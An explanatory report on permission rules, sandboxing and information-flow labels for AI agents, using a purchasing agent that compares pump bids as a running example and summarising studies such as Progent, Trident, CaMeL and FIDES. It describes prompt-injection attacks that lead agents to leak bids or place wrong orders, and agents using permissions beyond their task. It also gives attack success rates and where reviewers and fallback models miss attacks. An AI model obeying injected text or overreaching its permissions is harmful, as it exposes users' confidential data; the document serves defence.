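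The list of permitted hosts in Claude Desktop with another provider can mislead administrators in a similar way. In Cowork, the fetch tool can't contact any host outside the list. In Code sessions, each entry becomes a rule that allows fetching from that host without a prompt, but the list doesn't block other hosts. By default, new Code sessions start in a mode that doesn't ask the user before fetching from those hosts either. An administrator who tested the list only in Cowork would overestimate its protection. To restrict fetches in Code sessions, they would have to require approval for them or remove the tool.

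OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that command rules in Codex apply to commands that run outside the sandbox, so an "allow" rule lets a command run without the sandbox or an approval prompt. OpenAI uses such rules for its own staff, for example to let Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub. Each rule names specific subcommands, which is much safer than allowing the whole program.

Written instructions don't belong to any of these layers. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it. The harness doesn't enforce an instruction such as "Never send bids to a search service," although it is useful guidance for the model.

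### Who may write the rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads settings from four files, some belonging to the user and some to the project, and an organisation can add managed settings. A refusal at any level overrides permission from the others, so a project can't allow something the user has refused.

Allow rules in a project's file take effect only after the user trusts the folder, because a stranger may have written the file to allow their own website. The trust dialog lists these rules. The project's rules that refuse access or require approval apply immediately, since they can only reduce access.

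On a personal computer without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a Claude Code add-on called a mod can approve a call that a rule blocks. Managed settings prevent this by default, and they can also make the administrator's rules the only ones that apply.

#### Codex's requirements file

OpenAI distinguishes managed defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. A requirement usually lists the permitted values of a setting. If the list contains only read-only and workspace-write modes and a user selects full access, Codex falls back to a permitted mode and tells the user.

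Administrators can also add command rules, but these may only forbid a command or require approval. They merge with the user's rules, and the strictest result applies. A mistake in this part of the file can block legitimate work but can't give an agent new permissions.

For other settings, Codex uses the first value it finds, even if a later one is stricter. It checks requirements from its cloud service first, then from the company's device-management system, then from a file on the computer. A permissive cloud setting would therefore override a stricter one in the local file.

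Groups can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a buyer belongs to a purchasing group, whose rule limits the sandbox, and an office group, whose rule requires approvals. Codex applies only the first matching group's rule, so the approval requirement might never take effect. Administrators should put everything a group needs in one rule and check the result on a member's computer.

#### Rules that ordinary users write

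*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background could protect themselves with their own rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, another relied on a reviewer model, and a third wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

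The group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that was asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

The categories were also broad, and some actions fell outside all of them and ran without a prompt. The study is a poor guide to how well a specialist's detailed rules would work. But it suggests that a purchasing department shouldn't leave each buyer to write a policy, and that rules should settle foreseeable cases in advance.

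### Labels on tools from MCP servers

An administrator can't write a sensible rule for an unfamiliar tool without knowing what it does. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach labels that describe each tool's behaviour:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't change anything.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something.
- `idempotentHint` means that repeating the same call has no further effect.
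- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does, and not only with a closed system such as the agent's own notes.

A tool can be both read-only and open-world. Web search changes nothing, but every query sends text to someone else. A harness that automatically allowed all read-only tools would let the purchasing agent include a bid in a search query.

The server supplies these labels, so a malicious server can label an upload tool as read-only and closed. An honest developer can also mislabel a tool, or change the tool and forget to update the label. Under the protocol's specification, clients are to treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully cover its effects.

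Having a model assign the labels doesn't solve this. Yan built a proxy in which Claude Sonnet 5 classifies each tool from its name, description and arguments. On 100 unfamiliar tools, it chose exactly the same set of action labels as human annotators for 69% and agreed on the main action for 90%. The sample deliberately included ambiguous tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. But the annotators read the same descriptions and didn't run the tools, so a false description could mislead both them and the model.

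A harness can safely act on a label that leads to more restriction. If a server labels its tool destructive, requiring approval does little harm even if the label is wrong. A label that would relax a rule needs independent support. If a tool is labeled as never contacting anyone, the department can run its server in a sandbox with no network. This prevents the tool from sending anything if the label is false, and doesn't stop it from working if the label is true.

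### Rules for a single task

A general policy has to cover everything the department might ask an agent to do, so it usually permits far more than one task needs. *OverAct* (2026) measured how often agents use the extra permissions, in more than 90,000 runs with seven models. The agents often called tools that the user's request didn't require. Exact lists of the necessary tools substantially reduced this without lowering task completion. The researchers already knew the right list for each benchmark task, but in practice a person or a system has to write it.

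*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write permission rules from the user's request. The rules cover tool names and arguments, and an ordinary program checks every call against them. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the program blocks calls that match no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try another way to finish the task.

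The agent may discover partway through that it needs another permission. After a tool returns a result, Progent handles this as follows:

1. A model decides whether the rules may need an update, without seeing the result.
2. If they do, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares the old policy with the new one.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it. Otherwise the update needs approval.

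Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The update from *P* to *P*′ is automatic only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). An update that removes ten permissions and adds one fails this test, because *P*′ allows calls that *P* did not. A misled model therefore can't give the agent a new permission through an automatic update.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions try to divert agents that handle banking, messages, travel and office work:

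| Policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated rules, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any untrusted text. Only 6% of the later updates expanded the policy. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

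Progent also supports general rules that apply to every task, and these can override a task's own rules. In the order Shi and colleagues define, if a general rule explicitly allows a call, Progent permits it without checking the task's rules. In their AgentDojo tests, the general rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. If an administrator classified web search that way, a task rule limiting queries to pump names would have no effect. Blocking a call whenever either set of rules forbids it would avoid the problem.

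### Keeping untrusted text away from the rule writer

When Progent updates a policy, the model reads text that an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text could lead the model to relax the rules. The solver detects the change, but protection then depends on whoever approves it.

*Trident* (2026) keeps the rule writer away from that text. Its example is an agent that handles a caterer's email and pays the invoice:

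1. An administrator writes the outer limits, and templates for common permissions. One template allows a payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, with the account number left blank.
2. Before anyone reads the email, a model writes the task's rules from the user's request and selects templates. It may lower the $5,000 limit but can't raise it.
3. A program checks that the task's rules stay within the administrator's limits.
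4. The agent looks up the caterer, and the program fills in the account number from the company's own vendor records.
5. If the agent requests something outside the task's rules but within the administrator's limits, the program normally asks the user. It refuses anything beyond the administrator's limits without asking.

If the email says that the caterer's bank details have changed, the new account number can't fill the blank, because it didn't come from the vendor records. Trident also uses rules that track data to limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the planning model.

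The researchers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in which the agent has to read the text that contains the attack. In nearly all of them, that text also helps determine what the agent should do. They deliberately used older models, because the newest ones resist the kinds of attack in such benchmarks:

| Model | Successful attacks with no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, Trident | Successful attacks on Trident if every request is approved |
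|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 33.9% | 55.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 3.9% |

When every update was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any request that named the attacker's target, so even an attentive user might have missed them. No attack on Trident succeeded if the user rejected every request that named the target. Real users make mistakes, so Trident's true rate would lie between zero and the figure in the last column.

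Trident's designers also created the benchmark and chose tasks that suit their system. The results are still good evidence that the rule writer shouldn't read untrusted text, because the comparison used the same models and attacks for both systems. With GPT-4.1, Trident's extra protection made a run cost 3.8 times as much as with Progent and required approval about once per run.

### When the model grants too much

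A rule writer that never sees an attack can still misjudge what a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this on 100 tasks from an invented company with 15 possible permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked from a few examples, while RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, had trained on 500 similar tasks:

| Model | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary one |
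|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both criteria at any setting. These are small or older models, and a current one might do better. But, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, users may notice only the mistakes that block legitimate work.

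Limits outside the model reduce the damage. When Noyan replaced the small model's decisions about external email with a fixed list, precision rose and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. For the purchasing agent, uploading images and contacting new hosts are similar cases, since both are risky and rarely necessary.

A person can also check the rules. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model wrote the policies for the experiments and the researchers checked them, but the paper acknowledges that some may still be too permissive or missing. Another approach is to train the agent to use less of its authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reduced a small model's excessive uses of authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, but says such training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

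The administrator's limits can also be too permissive. In the AgentDojo tests of *Trident*, one of 909 attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded even with an attentive user. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a web page, which the administrator's policy allowed for any task without approval.

### A policy for the purchasing agent

The following policy divides the work between two agents. The collector searches the web and never receives the bids. The comparer reads the bids and has no web tools. An administrator writes the policy once, and the buyer supplies the list of pumps for each task.

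```
POLICY pump comparison
  expires:          when the buyer closes the task, or after 8 hours
  no rule matches:  REFUSE
  rules conflict:   REFUSE beats ASK, and ASK beats ALLOW

  pumps   = models the buyer listed before the task began
  bidders = websites of companies that have submitted bids

AGENT collector
  ALLOW  search         if the query is "<pump> price", with <pump> in pumps
                        stored results only, at most 3 searches per pump
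  ALLOW  fetch          if a search in this task returned the exact address
                        at most 30 fetches in total
  REFUSE fetch          if the address or any redirect is on a site in bidders
  ALLOW  image_search   if the query is "<pump> photo", with <pump> in pumps
                        at most 3 results per pump
  ASK    image_upload   if the file is in the "cropped" folder
                        and the recipient is the approved image service
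                        each approval covers one upload
  ALLOW  shell_network  if the host is rates.bank.example
  ALLOW  run_script     in a sandbox that can't read the "bids" folder
  ALLOW  write_file     in the "market" folder

AGENT comparer
  REMOVE search, fetch, image_search, image_upload
  REFUSE shell_network  to every host
  ALLOW  read_file      in the "bids" and "market" folders
  ALLOW  run_script     in a sandbox with these file and network limits
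  ALLOW  write_file     for the comparison table only
```

Four calls show how it works:

| Call | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The collector searches for "K-40 price" | Search is allowed | The harness runs the search |
| The collector fetches a page on Northgate's site that a search returned | One rule allows it and another refuses it | The harness refuses the call |
| The collector asks to upload a cropped photo of a nameplate | Upload needs approval | The buyer sees the photo and the recipient, and decides |
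| The comparer runs a script that tries to download exchange rates | The script is allowed, but its network access isn't | The script starts, and the sandbox blocks the connection |

If the collector added "under $18,400" to its first query, no rule would match and the harness would refuse the search. The request in the last call doesn't show the harness what the script will do, so the sandbox has to enforce the rule. The comparer should use the exchange rates the collector has already saved.

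In Claude Code, the two agents would need separate sessions with separate settings, because subagents share a sandbox. The limit on search queries would also need a hook that checks each call before it runs, since an allow rule can't match the query. This would still be true if the department ran its own search tool on an MCP server, because Claude Code skips rules in settings files that match an MCP tool's arguments. It lists the skipped rules when an interactive session starts, and the administrator should check that list before giving the comparer real bids.

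## Permissions that depend on what the agent has read

The purchasing department's policy uses two agents so that the one that searches never receives the bids. If a single agent handled both the searches and the bids, a search for "K-40 pump price" couldn't reveal anything about the bids before the agent opened them, but any query might afterwards. A fixed rule for its search tool would either always allow searches, which permits leaks once the bids are open, or always refuse them, which stops the agent from finding prices.

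The alternative is a permission that changes with what the agent has read. Such permissions take effort to set up, and they would matter less if models could be trusted to ignore instructions in web pages.

### How well models resist prompt injection

Current models ignore nearly all the injected instructions in standard tests. The rates that Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100. For newer models, Anthropic reports a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks come from public competitions of the kind that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

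| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reported.

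The scores depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The 4.8% in the table comes from a later report, for which Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Attacks that adapt succeed much more often than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The strongest version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. With Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed, so this stress test doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

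When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in that test, and all the attacks that succeeded without the probes were against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A product is therefore only as resistant to attack as the weakest model that may answer, and a harness could reduce the risk by withdrawing some tools whenever the older model takes over.

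Results also vary with the setting. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat, but 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. The purchasing agent faces these hidden instructions. OpenAI has since released newer models.

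A 0.1% rate is low for one buyer, but a malicious page can reach many agents. If 10,000 read it and the rate held, about ten would follow its instructions. These tests also don't measure how often a model puts a bid into a query when nobody is attacking it. A check outside the model can cover both attacks and unprompted leaks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on a model's test scores. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

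- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because it includes actions such as placing an order. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

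The purchasing department can satisfy the rule by removing any one property:

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Compare the bids with price lists that staff have checked, and email the result | The open web |
| Private data | Search the web for prices | The bids |
| Outside actions | Compare the bids with catalogues collected earlier | Live searches and orders |

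The department's collector has no private data, and its comparer can't send anything out. Strictly, the comparer changes state when it saves the table, but it is only allowed to write to that file.

Meta also lets an agent move from one combination to another during a session. A single purchasing agent could collect prices from the web before reading any bids, then lose its web tools when it opens the first bid. The harness only needs to track whether the agent has read anything in the bids folder and, once it has, block every outgoing call until the session ends.

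Once the switch turns off the agent's web tools, they have to stay off for the rest of the session, because closing the file doesn't remove the bids from the model's context. The agent can safely have its web tools back only in a new session that starts without notes from the old one.

#### When two properties are enough for harm

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". Willison has objected to this label because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. For example, a hostile page might lead the purchasing agent to send a distributor a binding order for the wrong pump.

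The other two pairs can also lead to harm, such as a false price in a catalogue or a bid emailed to a competitor by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is a good first test of whether an outsider could steal data through a session, but passing it doesn't show that the session is safe.

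The rule is also imprecise because, once the agent has opened a bid, the switch blocks it from downloading exchange rates as well as from uploading the bids. A more precise rule has to consider what each call contains.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates the labels as a program works on the data, and applies rules based on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends it as a layer on top of least-privilege access. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of parties who may read a piece of data *x*. When a program combines *x* and *y*, only parties who may read both may read the result:

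*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

A call that sends data *z* to a recipient *p* may proceed only if *p* ∈ *R*(*z*).

Anyone may read the name of a pump. Northgate's bid has three permitted readers: the purchasing department, Northgate itself, and the company that hosts the model, which has to process the bid. For the two queries from the earlier example, the rule gives:

| Query | Built from | Permitted readers | May the search service receive it? |
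|---|---|---|---|
| "K-40 pump price" | The public name | Everyone | Yes |
| "K-40 pump cheaper than Northgate bid $18,400" | The name and the bid | Everyone ∩ {department, Northgate, model's host} = {department, Northgate, model's host} | No |

The same calculation handles cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose the agent compares Northgate's bid with one from its rival Eastmoor. The permitted readers of the comparison are {department, Northgate, model's host} ∩ {department, Eastmoor, model's host} = {department, model's host}. Neither supplier may see the comparison, although each may see its own bid.

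#### Why a language model makes this harder

An ordinary program that builds a query from a template uses known values, so the harness can calculate the label exactly. A language model writes each query from its whole context, and nobody can tell reliably which parts influenced the words. The cautious assumption is that everything did. For a context containing items *x*₁ to *xₙ*, any query the model writes then has these permitted readers:

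*R*(query) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*xₙ*)

Once the context contains a single bid, the harness blocks even a search for "K-40 pump price", which it allowed a minute earlier. The agent could be searching for the K-40 because Northgate's bid was the lowest, and the search itself would then reveal information about the bids.

The drawback is that labels tend to accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion: every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything", so the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart. An agent that has read both bids and 20 web pages would be allowed to send its results to almost nobody. Practical designs are therefore meant to keep restricted data out of the context that chooses the agent's actions.

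#### Labels for where data came from

A separate label can record which sources influenced a value. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of those sources. Combining data joins the sets:

*S*(*x* combined with *y*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*)

The harness permits an action only when *S* ⊆ *T*, where *T* is the set of parties allowed to influence that action. For an order, *T* might contain only the buyer and the department. If the agent had read a seller's page, its sources *S* would include the seller, and the harness would refuse the order or send it for approval. This addresses Willison's objection to the Rule of Two, because the check works even when the agent has no private data.

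*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) implements both kinds of label with an existing programming library. In its example, a program reads a page from phony.com, and phony.com then appears in the program's label. When the program tries to write somewhere that only the user may influence, the library stops it with an error.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied these ideas to agents. Both build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* summarises. In this pattern, a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted data, and the privileged model that has tools never sees that data.

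CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich among others, turns the user's request into a program. For the pump comparison it would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the buyer's request, but no bids or web pages. It writes a short program that searches for each pump's price, reads the bids and fills in the table.
2. An interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
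3. When a step involves free text, such as finding the price on a seller's page, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value in a required format.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. If the program puts a bid into a search query, the interpreter refuses the call.

A seller's page can supply a false price, but it can't add a step to the program, which was written before any model read the page. Progent's initial rules also get much of their strength from being set before the model reads any pages. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

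Fixing the program in advance makes some tasks awkward. If the agent reads in a catalogue that the K-45 has replaced the K-40, it needs a search that the program doesn't contain.

Microsoft's FIDES handles this better because it keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. It limits what enters the context instead:

1. The harness keeps a label for the planning model's whole context.
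2. When a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it. If the model needs the full contents, it can reveal the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label.
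4. Before each call, the harness checks the labels of the context and the arguments.

The purchasing agent could keep the bids in variables while it searched for prices, then pass them to a program that fills in the table. Its context would never contain a bid, so its searches would remain unrestricted. If it read a bid into its context halfway through, the harness would block later searches.

FIDES also completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with its checks on. These results come from an earlier generation of models, and AgentDojo's attacks are easier to defend against than adaptive attacks. The results are now more useful as evidence of how much such checks limit the tasks an agent can complete than as a measure of security.

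### Leaks through the choice of action

Tracking only the contents of each call misses some leaks. Suppose a program searches for "K-40 price" if Northgate's bid is the lowest and for "M-12 price" if it isn't. Both queries contain only public names, so a check of their contents would permit either. But anyone who knows the program and sees the query learns whether Northgate's bid is the lowest. Liang and colleagues used a similar leak to infer users' questions from the links that agents opened.

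*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their conversations, points out that FIDES's guarantee of confidentiality ignores this kind of dependence. Its own rule includes the data that determined whether the call would happen:

*R*(call) = *R*(arguments) ∩ *R*(conditions that led to the call)

In the example, the condition depends on the bids, so the search service isn't a permitted reader of either query.

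The aim is noninterference, which means that changing a secret doesn't change what an outsider sees. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the guarantee concerns probabilities. For any two possible bids *a* and *b*, an outsider's view must satisfy:

Pr(view | bid = *a*) = Pr(view | bid = *b*)

The guarantee does not cover what someone might learn from whether the program finishes. This could matter to the department if, for example, the agent stopped whenever a bid exceeded its budget and a supplier could see that no order followed.

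*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes another design, which lets an agent read private records and then checks what it sends. Ordinary code logs which private records the agent reads. When the agent tries to send something, the code classifies the destination and gives a content checker the outgoing text and all of those records. The checker can therefore recognise a paraphrased bid that a simple text filter would probably miss.

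The agent can't influence the code that applies this logic, so the check takes place however the agent interprets its task. The paper says that this guarantees confidentiality, but the content checker is a model working from a prompt, and its verdict can be wrong. For a secret as short as a bid, a rule that compares sets of readers is safer.

### What label tracking costs

The seven percentage points that CaMeL lost on AgentDojo are an average, and the loss varies by task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and that cautious rules can prevent both. Such rules would hinder the purchasing agent little when it looks up a fixed list of pumps, but much more if the buyer asked it to negotiate with suppliers, because every message would depend on the bids and on what strangers had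 written.

Someone also has to assign the labels. If each supplier's bid goes into its own folder, the harness can derive the readers from the folder's name, so a tender with 12 bidders needs 12 labels. The department must also record who receives data through each tool, including the search service, the image service and any MCP server. A mistake here can go unnoticed. If a staff member saves a bid in the folder for public price lists, the harness will treat it as public and send it anywhere. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumed an honest policy author and that none dealt with errors in the policy.

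The checks themselves add little delay, because comparing two short lists of readers takes almost no time. The delay and expense come from extra model calls, such as those to the quarantined model, so CaMeL's token use is the more informative figure.

Researchers have proposed two ways to make labels less restrictive. One is to replace a hard label with an estimate of how much information an output carries about each source. A query might then be labeled as depending heavily on the pump's name and hardly at all on the bid. That would permit many more useful calls, but an estimate can be wrong, and about 20 bits are enough to reveal a bid.

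The other proposal is to apply looser rules to authenticated sources than to anonymous pages. If a manufacturer digitally signs its specifications, for example, the harness can confirm who wrote them. A signature doesn't prove the contents are true, so this approach suits a manufacturer's data sheet better than a bidder's claims about its own prices.

It's hard to say which design offers the best tradeoff, because Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with finer-grained permission systems on the same benchmark. Separate agents need far fewer labels for a task that divides as neatly as the pump comparison.

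### A separate agent for the web

A web-reading agent can use search and fetch tools freely if it holds no private data. The purchasing department's collector is one example. Anthropic suggests that such an agent should return structured facts instead of raw text, so that strangers' sentences don't enter the main agent's context. For each price it finds, the collector could fill in a record with five fields:

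| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Pump | A model on the buyer's list |
| Price | A whole number from 1 to 999,999 |
| Currency | A code on the department's list |
| Date | A valid date, or "unknown" |
| Source | The number of a search result that the harness has stored |

An ordinary program checks each record and discards any that don't fit. The comparer never receives a product description, a web address or a comment from the collector. A hostile page might still mislead the collector, but it could affect the comparer only through these five values, none of which can hold a written instruction.

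#### Why the facts remain untrusted

A record can have the right format and still be false. If a page falsely gives the K-40's price as $9,000, the record passes every check, and Northgate's bid of $18,400 looks like a bad offer. The source label from information-flow control should therefore stay on the record and appear in the comparison table. A buyer who sees that the $9,000 came from an unknown seller can check the price before rejecting Northgate.

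Free-text summaries are riskier because an instruction that survives in one appears to come from another part of the same system. Anthropic warns that attackers gain a new way to attack if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from "us". The harness should attribute a summary to the same sources as the pages behind it and give it no more trust than those pages.

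Taking the median price from several sources limits the effect of one false price. Suppose the collector finds prices of $19,000 and $19,400 on honest sites and $9,000 on a hostile one. The mean is $15,800, but the median is $19,000. If only one of the three prices is false, the median always falls within the range of the two honest prices. This protection fails if the same company runs two of the three sites, so the department should choose the sites in advance.

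The quarantined model in Willison's pattern can't call tools, but a web-reading agent has to. ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, can allow tool calls because the labels restrict which ones a sub-agent may make after reading untrusted data. For instance, the collector could run another search after reading a hostile page but couldn't submit a form. In a larger system, labels also have to pass between agents. Rashidi describes SEAgent, which records the interactions among agents and tools in an information-flow graph so an agent can't gain access by asking a more privileged one to act for it.

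#### What the main agent sends back

Data also passes from the main agent to the web-reading agent. If the comparer could ask the collector to "find a K-40 for less than $18,400", the bid would enter a context with web access. The harness should treat each request as an outgoing call and restrict it to the same kind of fixed fields, such as a pump's name.

Even a request that contains only a pump's name can reveal something about the bids if the comparer chooses the name after reading them, as in the K-40 and M-12 example. The department can avoid this by giving the collector the full list of pumps before the comparer opens any bid, and accepting no further requests during the task. If a price is missing, the buyer can start a new collection for the whole list, which takes more searches but doesn't reveal which pump prompted it.

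## Who approves exceptions

The purchasing department's rules will sometimes block a call that the buyer needs. The list of permitted hosts may leave out a bank that publishes exchange rates, or the only picture of an old pump may be on the buyer's phone. A person, or a reviewer model in their place, then decides whether to allow an exception, unless a fixed rule blocks all such requests.

### From a blocked action to a decision

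Suppose the collector runs in Codex, and its script tries to download rates from a second central bank that isn't on the list:

1. The proxy finds no rule that allows the bank's host and refuses the connection.
2. Codex checks whether its settings permit a request for approval. If they don't, the refusal is final and the agent has to manage without the rates.
3. If they do, Codex pauses the action and sends the request to the buyer or to a reviewer model.
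4. After an approval, the script runs with the extra access. After a denial, the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

According to OpenAI, a user can keep some kinds of approval prompt and have Codex automatically reject the others.

How long an exception lasts depends on its form:

| Decision | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves one action | That action | Until the action ends |
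| A person chooses "don't ask again" for a website in Claude Code | Every fetch from that site | Into later sessions in the same project |
| Codex's reviewer model approves a request | That action | Until the action ends |
| A user overrides the reviewer model's denial | The identical action | One retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |
| A fixed rule refuses | Every matching call | Until someone changes the rule |

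*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to rely on automatic reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

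The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. If four of 200 prompts are dangerous, a careful user might refuse those four and ten harmless ones, while a careless user might approve all four and refuse 14 harmless ones. Both approve 186 of the 200 prompts, or 93%, but only the careful user prevents any harm. A reviewer model, which isn't subject to fatigue, can approve an even higher share. In a sample of actions at OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%.

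Commands can run inside the sandbox without the user's approval, so the user gets fewer prompts. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce 200 prompts to 32. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the user would spend about four minutes on prompts instead of 26.

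The approval rate depends on which prompts the sandbox removes. If it removes them at random, about two of the original 14 refusals remain and the rate stays near 93%. If it removes only requests that the user would have approved, all 14 refusals remain and the rate falls to 18 out of 32, or 56%. The approval rate can therefore fall because the prompts are better chosen, even if the user is no more careful than before.

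Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching the agent's overall direction and stepping in when it goes wrong. This can work for a long programming task, but it does little to prevent a leak through a search query, because the query is sent before anyone can interrupt.

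### How often people catch a dangerous request

To measure how much attention people pay to approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor study 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands.

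Testers showed fatigue within sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A sandbox that reduces 200 prompts to 32 would keep a user below 50, but refusing only 17% of dangerous commands is still poor protection.

The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer model had allowed, so using both would still have missed 110 of the 1,053. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make automatic review the default. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

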